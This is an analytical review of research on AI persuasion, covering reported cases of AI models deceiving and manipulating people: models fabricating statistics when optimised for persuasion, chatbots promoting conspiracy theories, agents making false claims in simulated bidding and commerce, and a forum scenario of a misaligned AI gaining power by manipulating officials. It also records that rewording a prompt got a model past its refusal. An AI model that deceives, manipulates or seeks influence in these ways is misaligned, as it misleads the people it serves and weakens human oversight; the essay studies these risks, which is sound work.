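The information prompt instructs the model to provide many specific studies, expert opinions and new facts, but doesn't instruct it to lie. Suppose a model has learned ten solid facts in favour of tram lines. If a campaign needs twenty-five claims, the model has to find fifteen more, and a language model can write a convincing statistic whether or not the statistic exists. This is probably why accuracy fell, although the experiments didn't trace where individual errors came from.

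Choosing among drafts can add to the problem, because the reward model was trained on changes in people's opinions, and people can't check much in a short chat. A statement that trams raise house prices by 14 per cent within two years may well score higher than a statement that they "often" raise them, and the score doesn't depend on whether the figure is correct.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether making false claims makes a model more persuasive. When they told one large Llama model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, and if anything slightly less. Conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. This suggests that the errors are a by-product of making many claims. The first test was weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims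 by only 2.5 percentage points.

False claims increase much faster when training rewards a model only for persuasion. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes training small open models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward. The models earned rewards only for shifting an AI listener's beliefs. In one test with stubborn listeners, a model went from fabricating about one claim per conversation to more than six after 100 rounds of training. It also fabricated more often when trained against stubborn listeners than against neutral ones. AI listeners may be easier to fool than people, or fooled by different things, so these numbers may not apply to human audiences.

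The loss of accuracy may also be shrinking as models improve. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, with the same information prompt. In July 2026, the model talked to 1,500 British adults about 60 of the same political positions, and 95.7 per cent of its claims were accurate by the same fact-checking method. It still shifted opinion by 12.6 points among people who received no warning about the model, though the researchers had chosen those positions because people had proved easy to persuade on them.

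This is far from 62 per cent, and it shows that a chatbot can be persuasive and almost entirely accurate. But the newer model made only about eight claims per conversation, while GPT-4o made more than 25 with the same prompt. Nobody has shown how accurate the newer model would be if a campaign pushed it to make three times as many.

### Whether truth has an advantage

Conspiracy theories are a better test of whether truth helps persuasion than most political positions, which have true facts on both sides. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. About nine in ten of these theories were false, according to the researchers' fact-checks. A chatbot then argued for or against each participant's theory.

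In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6, a difference that could be due to chance. The standard version of GPT-4o was also about equally persuasive in both directions. Its safeguards rarely stopped it from arguing for the theory, which it tried to do in 97 per cent of the conversations where it was told to. Participants liked the misleading chatbot better, rating its arguments as stronger and saying they learned more new information from it, perhaps because it encouraged a suspicion they already partly held.

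True arguments did produce large shifts in belief more often. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. After a second conversation that rebutted the false claims, people who had heard the case for the theory believed it less than they had at the start. But the same researchers provided that correction immediately, and misled voters can't count on getting one.

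In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues also instructed the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The chatbot arguing against the theories lost no detectable persuasive power. The one arguing for them lost about two-thirds of its effect and raised belief by only 4.6 points. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15 per cent of conversations in which it didn't argue for the theory at all, often because it began laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. But even when it did argue for the theory as instructed, it kept only 64 per cent of its earlier effect.

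A truthfulness requirement therefore reduces the persuasiveness of the wrong side far more, but that side can still persuade people. A chatbot can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which researchers call paltering. Most of the claims GPT-4o made in support of conspiracy theories were accurate even before the researchers told it to be truthful. In the tram vote, a chatbot could accurately report that three cities went over budget on their tram lines and never mention the twenty that didn't, and checking its claims one by one wouldn't reveal the omission.

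The fourth experiment compared four newer models, all explicitly allowed to invent evidence. The results for the chatbots arguing for conspiracy theories varied widely.

| Model | Change in belief | Share of claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 4% |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, so belief in the theory fell. A company can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of use, though three of the four companies hadn't at the time. Among the other three models, the one that told the fewest falsehoods raised belief the most. The models differ in too many ways for this to prove much, but it fits the finding that lying more doesn't make a chatbot more convincing.

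Costello and colleagues also had participants in this experiment write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Among people who heard the case against the theory, the share who would publicly promote it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publicly argue against it rose by 22. The case for the theory had much less effect. Even the most successful model raised the share who would promote it by only about 9 points, which could be chance. People seem to be more careful about what they would post than about what they privately believe. If that holds for real posts, false beliefs would spread from person to person more slowly than the shifts in private belief suggest.

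When people judge advice rather than a theory they have already heard of, they learn that an AI is wrong only if something reveals it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer difficult two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor. Some had an AI that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer.

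When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, participants quickly learned which AI to trust: they trusted the reliable one 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, and the one that was always right did no better. Arguing for the truth helped only when participants had been very confident in their first answer.

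These questions were hard enough that students in a trial run did no better than guessing, so participants had little knowledge to check the AI against. Voters are often in the same position. A voter who lives on a planned tram route can spot a false claim about where it runs, but will get no feedback before polling day on a claim about what the line will do to house prices in ten years.

### Who can use the levers

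Anyone with access to a chatbot can use the most effective prompt, a paragraph of ordinary English that the researchers published. Safeguards in commercial models sometimes interfere, but rewording the request can get around them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that GPT-5.6 Terra refused in five of ten trial runs to argue for a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals". When they changed the ending to say that some of these people "may pay more tax", the model argued for the policy every time.

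Users of small open models can go further, because no company can switch off a model that runs on their own computer. With the reward model, Llama 3.1 8B became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that a model of this kind can run on a laptop. But the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, which needs a data centre and OpenAI's cooperation, and it learned from tens of thousands of conversations with paid volunteers. A small group could probably copy the approach with an open reward model, but it would still need the conversation data.

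Cheaper methods exist, but their results are less certain. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that an open model with 8 billion parameters became more persuasive after training on examples of persuasive text, with only a small set of added weights adjusted. This kind of imitation made no clear difference in the British experiments, and it isn't obvious why the results differ. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes training a 3-billion-parameter model against an AI listener instead of human volunteers. The model improved but remained well behind the leading commercial ones.

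The companies that build those leading models can combine every method of making a model persuasive. They control a model's size and post-training, and they have far more conversations to learn from than any campaign or research team. They may also make a model more persuasive without trying to. OpenAI could have updated GPT-4o for a different purpose, such as giving fuller answers, and still have produced a model that changed more minds and got more facts wrong.

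## How much more persuasive AI could become

In the British policy experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to AI for a quarter of an hour. The human groups won over between 24 and 34 per cent. The AI result falls short of strong superpersuasion, the power to talk most people into almost anything, because the debaters had picked proposals they expected to argue well, nobody spoke for the other side, and participants lost nothing by changing their minds. Most of the effect had also disappeared ten months later. A strong superpersuader would have to win over people who hold firm opinions, hear objections from others and stand to lose money or friends, and then keep them convinced.

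Packing more claims into each conversation is unlikely to make AI much more persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, persuasion rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of checkable claims, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. AI at full speed made about 37 claims per conversation and moved people 4.2 points further than the slowed-down AI, which made about 12. If the claims explain the whole gap, a doubling is worth about 2.6 points. Another 4.2 points would then take about 114 claims in one conversation, and raising the effect from 13 points to 50 would take more than half a million. The pattern can't be trusted that far beyond the data, but it suggests that AI would need some other source of influence, and people who expect much stronger persuasion have proposed several.

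### Learning from millions of conversations

A canvasser may hold thousands of conversations but rarely finds out which ones had a lasting effect. In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Kokotajlo suggested that many persuasive strategies work only in a very specific form, which no human has the data to find. An AI system with records of millions of conversations might find it. In Kokotajlo's invented example, the system raises a philosophical puzzle, waits until the listener is flustered, sympathetically changes the subject, and makes its intended argument a week later. In the example, this raises its success rate from 10 per cent to 50.

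The data to train a more persuasive AI would be affordable. Barnes calculated in *Risks from AI persuasion* that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations with people paid $20 an hour. That is more than 500 times as many conversations as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model, which helped commercial models only a little. Nobody has shown how quickly such gains would grow with more data.

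Choosing what to train the system on is harder. A survey straight after a chat records only what someone is willing to say then. Barnes pointed out that researchers would find it much harder to learn whether people had changed their minds for good and acted differently as a result. A system trained on immediate answers might therefore get better at producing changes that fade. Companies whose users come back every day could measure later opinions much more cheaply than researchers can. The UK's AI Security Institute does not allow Hackenburg and colleagues to share most of their transcripts, partly because someone could use transcripts labelled with their effects to train a more persuasive model.

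### Companions and assistants

Barnes thought the main limit on persuasion was time. A political campaign gets a few minutes of a voter's week, whereas a friend or partner gets hours and probably has much more influence. Barnes therefore described two kinds of AI that would persuade people through long relationships, and a more powerful kind that would not need such relationships. Each would have to succeed with about half of its users.

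| Kind of AI | What it would achieve | Barnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | People who know it may lie and fake evidence still trust it above other sources for the next few days | 15% |
| Companion | After some months, it influences its user's opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | Its user trusts it above friends on questions they can't check, and lets it filter their news | 30% |

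The estimates give the chance that each would become technically possible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans. Barnes called them "very made-up numbers".

The argument about companions and assistants is that companies will build them anyway because they are profitable. People will then spend a lot of time with them and come to trust them, and whoever controls the AI will be able to choose the opinions it passes on. Barnes also argued that an AI doesn't have to convince someone permanently if they trust it enough to come back before the effect wears off.

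The comparison with a partner is the weakest part. Barnes admitted that it is hard to find good data on how much partners change each other's views. Couples may agree largely because people choose partners who already think as they do. Partners also share a home, money and friends, which gives them reasons to compromise that a chatbot's user doesn't have. A user who tires of hearing about politics can also switch to another app.

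Much depends on whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month, and each adds the same amount. If a third of the effect survives each month, as it did among American voters, the total levels off at 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 and so on, or 1.5 times the effect of a single conversation. If five-sixths survives, which would roughly fit the British follow-up, the total levels off at six times. With an effect of 13 points per conversation, that would be 78 points, which is more than most people have room to move, so later conversations would have to add less than the first, though nobody knows how much less.

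The few studies of repeated contact cover only short periods. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected conversations from 770 Italian adults who talked to the same AI model once a week for four weeks about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. Everyone talked to an AI, so the study can't separate the AI's influence from changes that would have happened anyway.

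*Whale You Go Green?* (2026) reports a stronger test, in which 576 people in the United States were randomly assigned to talk to animated AI characters, use a text chatbot or do neither. The characters encouraged people to choose sustainable products. At the later follow-up, people who had talked to a beluga whale character differed most clearly from those who had no conversation. But participants had been through a series of sessions by then, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the first conversation and how much from later ones.

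Some effects last long enough for a regular user to come back before they fade. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations shifted people's moral judgements for at least two weeks. But none of this research covers anything close to the years that someone might spend with an assistant.

### Reaching people through other people

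An AI could persuade someone indirectly by advising a person who talks to them. Kokotajlo imagined a "coach" that reads that person's past conversations with the target and suggests what to say next. This would combine a machine's knowledge with the trust people place in a friend. Coaching barely helped the elite debaters, but they had to write their own messages afterwards. Someone who received suggestions during the conversation might do better.

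*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post, argues that an AI could seek power by working through people, and would need to be only a little more persuasive than the most successful human leaders. Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte took control of whole countries, so roughly human abilities can be enough. An AI could back many ambitious people at once and concentrate on those who made progress. The post claims it would find recruits easily, since some chatbot users have already wrecked their lives under the influence of an AI that made them feel historically important. The most valuable recruits would be the heads of AI companies, whose models write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to almost a billion people.

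The post began as a reply to a friend who thought power worked something like an efficient market, in which rivals notice any new way of gaining power and push back. It also answers the objection that dictators were just lucky, arguing that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance and that an AI could also wait for an opportunity.

The argument is weakest where it moves from a few dictators who succeeded to an AI that could reliably produce one. The post concedes that most people with such ambitions fail. Those who succeeded also had armies and party organisations, and faced governments that were already collapsing, so their careers don't show what persuasion can do by itself. An AI that backed many candidates would also create many chances for someone to expose the plan. The chatbot users are weak evidence too, because they show that AI can badly mislead some people, not that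 it can make most people do what it wants. Barnes noted that brain damage and drugs can produce extraordinary delusions, but that convincing someone of a belief chosen in advance seems much harder.

### Trust earned by being right

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical politician whose AI assistant has a long record of good advice. The politician once ignored its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the assistant warns that a longtime adviser is secretly working against the politician. The chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences, a think tank has published a damning report on the adviser's foreign policy advice, and angry constituents are writing in. The warning is false, and AI helped produce much of the evidence for it.

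The story assumes that officials will use AI for much of their work, and that AI will influence their colleagues and select the information that reaches them. It also assumes that AI will be right so often that officials gain by trusting it and fall behind if they stop to check. A false claim would then look just like the many true ones before it. The post doesn't suggest that AI could convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3, but a surprising yet believable lie could do plenty of damage.

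Jones and colleagues tested a small version of this in one of their quiz experiments, where every participant got feedback. The advisor argued for the right answer on either all or half of the first four questions, then always disagreed with the participant on the fifth. An AI with a perfect record persuaded the participant over 90 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for an AI with a mixed record. Human advisors gained little from a perfect record, succeeding 51 per cent of the time with one and 45 per cent without.

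A good record mostly preserved trust that was already there, since the AI had won 83 per cent of disagreements in the first conversation. People were also slow to act on their distrust. In another experiment, participants rated an AI that had been wrong four times in a row at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet it persuaded them 61 per cent of the time on a question they were unsure about. These were quiz questions with no money at stake, and a politician deciding whether to dismiss a colleague would presumably take more care.

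The politician is fooled only if every check fails at once. The adviser can answer the accusation, and a rival's AI might find the flaws in the report. The scenario is most plausible if the same AI, or several AIs working together, is behind every source the politician consults. According to the post, competing AIs might expose one another, but they probably would not always have the motive or opportunity.

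One commenter compared AI to human technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field and have political biases, but haven't destroyed democracies. The post's author replied that human advisers have never had so much control over what decision-makers and their colleagues read. The commenter also thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for a problem that comes from deferring to a competent adviser. An AI could therefore gain this kind of influence without being especially eloquent.

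### Reasons to expect a ceiling

How much more persuasive AI could become depends partly on how gullible people are. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on AI persuasion, describes a long dispute between researchers who think people are easy to exploit and those who think people are fairly good at judging what to believe. If people have mental weaknesses that a persuader can exploit whatever the message, AI could learn to use them to change beliefs quickly. But even an excellent persuader would need a plausible case if people mostly weigh what they hear.

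The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, one of the best-known defenders of the second view, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that misinformation is barely a problem today and is unlikely to become one soon. In *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier argues that people compare new claims with what they already believe, and look for good reasons and for signs that the speaker is competent and well-meaning. Evolution would have favoured these habits because people who believed everything would have been easy to exploit. Barnes doubted for similar reasons that a stranger could change someone's important decisions in a short conversation, and added that MKUltra, the CIA's secret mind-control research programme, had little success.

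These defences may work less well against AI. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) proposes that the qualities that make AI useful could also help it get past people's defences against bad information. This is only a hypothesis, but one result from Jones and colleagues fits it. Participants who got no feedback rated the AI that was always wrong as more deceptive than the one that was always right, yet they followed it just as readily. Trusting a source with a good record is normally sensible, so the defences Mercier describes offer less protection against an assistant that is usually right than against a stranger making an implausible claim.

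Firm opinions and limited attention are further obstacles. Barnes cited figures showing that only about 5 per cent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, a period with two presidential elections. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will still follow little political news even when AI is everywhere, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve. In the Italian study, only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four weekly conversations. Assistants partly avoid the problem of limited attention, because people open them for their own reasons and may ask about politics in passing.

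Overall, the evidence makes it seem unlikely that an unfamiliar chatbot could achieve strong superpersuasion in a short conversation. The evidence is much less informative about an assistant that someone has trusted for years.

### What a modest advantage is enough for

Most of the six claims behind the race to the bottom don't require strong superpersuasion. Both tram campaigns would rent a chatbot for even a small advantage if it were cheap. Kokotajlo similarly argued that the coach would be valuable even if it made requests only 30 per cent more likely to succeed. AI's reach depends more on its price and popularity than on how persuasive it is.

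Greater persuasive power could, however, make truth matter less. In the quiz experiment that compared human and AI advisors, humans succeeded 65 per cent of the time when they argued for the right answer and 33 per cent when they argued for the wrong one. For AI, the figures were 78 and 63 per cent. The gap was smaller for AI, though that difference could be due to chance. If better persuaders do depend less on being right, competitors will have less reason to be accurate as AI improves.

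Small effects could also damage collective reasoning if they reached most of the population and didn't cancel out or prompt a correction. The strength of persuasion matters most for the last claim, that worse reasoning makes people lose control. An AI could gain power through persuasion within a few months only if it had strong superpersuasion or the public already deferred to it on almost everything. A society could lose control more gradually through many slightly worse decisions, and a cheap, modest advantage in persuasion might be enough to cause that if every campaign, seller and government had it.

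## When competition between persuaders rewards or punishes accuracy

Suppose each tram campaign has to choose between two chatbots. The accurate one makes only claims the campaign has checked, while the unrestrained one makes whatever claims win votes. Suppose too that a campaign gains 3 percentage points of the vote if it is the only one using the unrestrained chatbot. The table shows the percentage of the vote a campaign would get, based on these invented numbers.

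| | Rival is accurate | Rival is unrestrained |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign is accurate | 50 | 47 |
| Campaign is unrestrained | 53 | 50 |

Each campaign gains 3 points by dropping its restraint, whatever its rival does. If both drop it, the vote returns to 50–50, as it would be if both had stayed accurate, but voters now believe more false things about trams. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

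The choice changes if inaccuracy costs enough. Let g be the gain from dropping restraint, p the chance that someone catches the campaign, and L what it then loses, with g and L both in points of the vote. On average, the unrestrained campaign comes out ahead by g − pL, so restraint fails when

g > pL

For example, if g is 3 points and L is 20, a campaign does better without restraint if the chance of detection is below 15 per cent.

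Voters probably contribute little to p, since participants in the experiments with debaters were poor at noticing false claims. Detection mostly depends on journalists, regulators and the rival campaign. The penalty L also varies. A referendum campaign that closes down after polling day has little to lose from a scandal a month later, whereas a shop that depends on returning customers has a lot.

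The gain g comes from giving up accuracy, not from using AI as such. In the experiments on political persuasion, false claims were no more persuasive than true ones, so an unrestrained campaign would gain mainly because its chatbot could make more claims. If newer models can make as many accurate claims, g will shrink.

### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training language models to win over an audience also makes them less honest. The title refers to an essay in which Moloch, a god who demands sacrifices, stands for competition that makes everyone give up things they value. The study used two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, short speeches for American political candidates, and social media posts about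 news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

The training worked like this:

1. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or article.
2. GPT-4o-mini played 20 different people, who read both messages, commented on them and chose one. One example of these characters is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.
3. In the simpler training method, called rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou trained the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, and discarded the other. In the second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.
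4. The trained model then competed against the original on 1,024 new items, and GPT-4o checked the messages for several kinds of harm.

Two equally good models would each win 50 per cent of the time. After training with text feedback, Qwen won 57.5 per cent of the contests on social media, 53.0 per cent in elections and 50.5 per cent in sales. Llama won 52.4, 54.9 and 55.9 per cent in the same three settings, respectively. Rejection fine-tuning produced slightly smaller gains on average.

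The next table shows what percentage of messages GPT-4o flagged before and after training with text feedback, with the relative change in brackets.

| Harm | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 to 1.27 (+39.6%) | 2.28 to 2.60 (+14.0%) |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.69 to 29.87 (+11.9%) | 23.02 to 24.97 (+8.5%) |
| Disinformation in speeches | 5.70 to 7.23 (+26.8%) | 5.08 to 6.41 (+26.2%) |
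| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 to 4.79 (+188.6%) | 7.78 to 5.53 (−28.9%) |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 to 1.86 (+16.3%) | 0.98 to 1.37 (+39.8%) |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Llama's misrepresentation rose by 14 per cent, or about three more pitches in every thousand. Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, a serious change, though it still affected fewer than one post in twenty.

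Success and harm didn't always rise together. On social media, Llama became more popular while producing less disinformation. In sales, Qwen's misrepresentation rose even though it won only slightly more often.

The paper's summary makes the trade-off look neater than it is because it pairs gains and harms from different models or training methods. It reports a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share alongside 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric. The gain came from Llama, but the harms came from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. For sales, the 6.3 per cent gain and the 14.0 per cent increase in deceptive marketing both came from Llama, but under different training methods.

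GPT-4o's checks also measured something narrower than honesty. The disinformation check flagged messages containing numbers that weren't in the source. It caught a post that put a bombing's death toll at 80 when the figure in the article was at least 78, but it would also flag a true statistic from elsewhere and miss a false claim without numbers. The populism check looked for phrases such as "take back", which may be divisive but aren't necessarily false. The sales check covered unfair or deceptive practices. For instance, one trained model described a watch case as made of soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone.

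El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in an urban or rural area. The models again became more popular, and again used more populist language (up 19 per cent on average) and more misrepresentation (up 18 per cent on average). But disinformation in speeches didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. So some of the harms seem to depend on the audience.

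El and Zou also tested one of the trained models on real people. Participants saw pairs of sales pitches, one by the original Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback, and picked the one that made them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925, or 56.2 per cent, close to the simulated result. El and Zou treated the 925 answers as independent, but the answers came from 38 people judging only 49 pairs of pitches, so the result is less certain than their statistics suggest.

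Falsehood can't explain much of that preference. At the rate measured with GPT-4o, only one or two of the 49 pitches from trained models would have misrepresented the product, so people must have preferred the others for their style or emphasis.

### Competition or approval

El and Zou describe their results as a race to the bottom caused by market competition, but during training each model's draft competed only with another draft by the same model. A company with no competitors could train a model the same way to sell more of its product. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) accordingly describes the models as "finetuned towards audience approval in a competitive setting".

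To isolate the effect of competition, researchers would have to compare three kinds of model: one trained to please an audience without a rival, one trained against a rival that was also adapting, and one that faced a rival able to point out its mistakes. El and Zou's experiment shows that pursuing approval can make a model less accurate. Competition gives companies a stronger reason to pursue approval, but El and Zou assumed that reason instead of testing it.

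The simulated audience also had no way to check what it read. In the tram example's terms, p was zero, so any gain was enough to reward inaccuracy. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up information, which might reduce the harm. Companies can also block some of this training. OpenAI refused to let El and Zou fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on election material, but did not restrict fine-tuning on sales or social media material.

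In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two AI agents bid against each other for a contract, each with a private description of its real abilities, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o played the client and chose between them using only their public statements. Even when the instructions didn't mention deception, agents made at least one false claim in 80 per cent or more of the sessions.

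In one version, an agent reviewed a session and then rewrote its own instructions. When the instructions allowed deception, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max made more false claims after this step, and its win rate rose from 12 to 56 per cent. But when bidders could question each other over several rounds, permission to deceive led to more false claims without raising win rates. Ying and colleagues conclude that selective deception works better than indiscriminate lying.

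This is better evidence about competition, but the client never learned which bids were false, and bidders had no later contract to lose. Bidders could challenge each other's statements but didn't know each other's real abilities. The experiment therefore shows what competition rewards when claims are nearly impossible to check.

Dishonesty can also appear without any special training. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 2,583 emails between AI agents running rival vending-machine businesses over a simulated year. The agents' instructions were to make a profit, and neither encouraged nor forbade deception. About 12.6 per cent of the emails contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices, and roughly two-thirds of these were false claims.

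Many of the false claims seem careless rather than calculated. Senders could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against their own bank records, and the agents' recorded reasoning rarely showed an intention to mislead. An agent that had recently received a dishonest email from another agent had 1.65 times the odds of replying dishonestly. This is only an association, and the study had no comparison group of non-competing agents. But if dishonesty does spread this way, one careless competitor could make others less honest even before anyone gains from it.

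### Rival persuaders in economic theory

Economists have long studied whether rival persuaders expose what a single persuader would hide. Much of this work uses a model called Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. In this model, a persuader, called the sender, decides what evidence to gather and must report the result honestly. The audience, called the receiver, knows how the sender gathered the evidence and updates its beliefs correctly.

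Suppose voters think the tram line has a 30 per cent chance of paying for itself, and will support it only if that chance is at least 50 per cent. With no new evidence, they reject the line. If the Yes campaign commissions a perfect study, voters support the line 30 per cent of the time.

The campaign can do better with a lenient study. Suppose the study always approves a line that would pay for itself, and also approves three in seven of those that wouldn't. The probability of approval is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7, or 60 per cent. An approved line has a 0.3/0.6 chance of paying for itself, exactly the 50 per cent that voters require. The campaign wins twice as often as it would with a perfect study, even though it tells no lies and voters know how lenient the study is.

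A No campaign with its own budget could spoil this plan. Whenever the lenient study approves the line, a stricter one would have an even chance of rejecting it, so the No campaign gains by paying for the stricter study. Gentzkow and Kamenica examined this kind of rivalry in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016). They assumed that each sender can run any test it likes, including one that builds on a rival's, and found that more competition then tends to give the receiver more information.

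The assumption matters because competition can, in general, either increase or reduce information. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows this and identifies the exact condition on the available evidence under which competition never leaves the receiver with less information than if the senders had colluded. In slides for a talk on this work, Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that media ownership rules, free speech law and courts in which two sides argue all rest on faith in competing persuaders. Their result means this faith is sometimes misplaced, for instance if the No campaign can't get the city's cost estimates.

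In other models, competition helps the receiver under particular conditions. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models sellers who each reveal something about the quality of their own offer. As the number of sellers grows, each reveals more, and in the limit they reveal everything. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) considers a receiver who consults only one of several senders. If the senders are even slightly unsure of one another's preferences, the receiver gets the full benefit of their information. Wu and Ye's laboratory experiment, also called *Competition in Persuasion*, provides some support from human behaviour. Two senders who spoke one after the other revealed more in total than a single sender did.

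All of these models assume that persuaders can leave out facts but can't invent them. They apply well to a campaign that picks its facts carefully, but a chatbot that invents a statistic violates this assumption.

### Drug makers whose biases cancel

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends this theory to conversations with AI. The paper examines whether a person can get honest help from several AI systems that all have hidden agendas. In its main example, a doctor consults AI systems built or sponsored by rival drug companies. Each company wants patients to get better but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug.

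The following invented numbers show how this could work. They measure, from 0 to 1, how good each treatment would be for the patient and how much each company wants the doctor to choose it.

| Treatment | Benefit to patient | Value to maker A | Value to maker B | Average of the makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Drug B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The maker of drug A wants the doctor to prescribe it, even though a competitor's drug B is better for the patient. Neither company shares the doctor's goal of benefiting the patient. But one company's gain from a biased prescription is the other's loss, so the biases cancel and the average of the two companies' goals exactly matches the patient's benefit.

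The general condition is that the user's goals lie close to the convex hull of the AI companies' goals. The convex hull contains every mixture of those goals whose weights are zero or more and add up to one. In symbols, the condition is

| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

for every action a and every possible state of the world y. Here u is the value of the outcome to the user, U₁ to U_k are its values to the k companies, w₁ to w_k are the weights, and c is a constant that can shift the whole scale up or down. The number ε is the largest remaining mismatch. It is zero in the two-drug example, with both weights equal to one half. The user doesn't need to know the weights, as long as suitable ones exist.

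The main proof starts with a Nash equilibrium, where no company can do better by changing only its own AI. Suppose the doctor is doing worse than they would with a perfectly honest adviser. If any one company made its AI perfectly honest, the doctor would learn the best treatment and do better. When ε is zero, the doctor's gain equals the weighted average of the companies' gains, so at least one company must gain too. That company could do better by making its own AI honest, so the original situation wasn't an equilibrium.

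Collina and colleagues prove three results, each of which assumes that the convex-hull condition holds:

1. If a perfectly honest AI could lead the user to the best action, the user does almost as well in every equilibrium with the biased ones. The loss is at most 2ε.
2. The user doesn't have to be perfectly rational. In this version, the user honestly tells each AI what they currently believe, and picks better actions more often but not always. They still do nearly as well as possible if the conversations are long enough and their own information overlaps with the AI's in a suitable way.
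3. If the user tests all the AI systems first and then uses only the best one, the loss is again at most 2ε compared with using a perfectly honest AI. This result needs no further assumption about who knows what.

In the second result, the user picks an action with probability proportional to e^(λm), where m is the user's estimate of its value and λ measures how reliably the user picks the best one. With n actions, mistakes of this kind lower the value the user gets by at most ln(n)/λ on average. With ten actions and a λ of 50, the loss is at most about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

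The theory stops helping when the companies share a bias. Suppose exercise would benefit the patient by 0.8, more than either drug, but each company values it at only 0.4 because neither sells it. Once the doctor is about to prescribe drug B, neither company gains by mentioning exercise. No mixture of the companies' goals matches the patient's benefit, and the smallest possible ε is 0.2. The theory guarantees the patient a benefit of only 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is worse than either drug. Adding a third drug company that also undervalues exercise wouldn't help.

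Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition might also hold because AI companies try to serve their users but err in different directions. If those errors are independent, they tend to cancel as the number of models grows. But their formula for how many models are enough gives large numbers, such as 415 for a 95 per cent chance of getting ε down to 0.1 with ten actions and ten states of the world. Fewer might be enough in practice, but leading models come from a handful of companies that use similar data and methods, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

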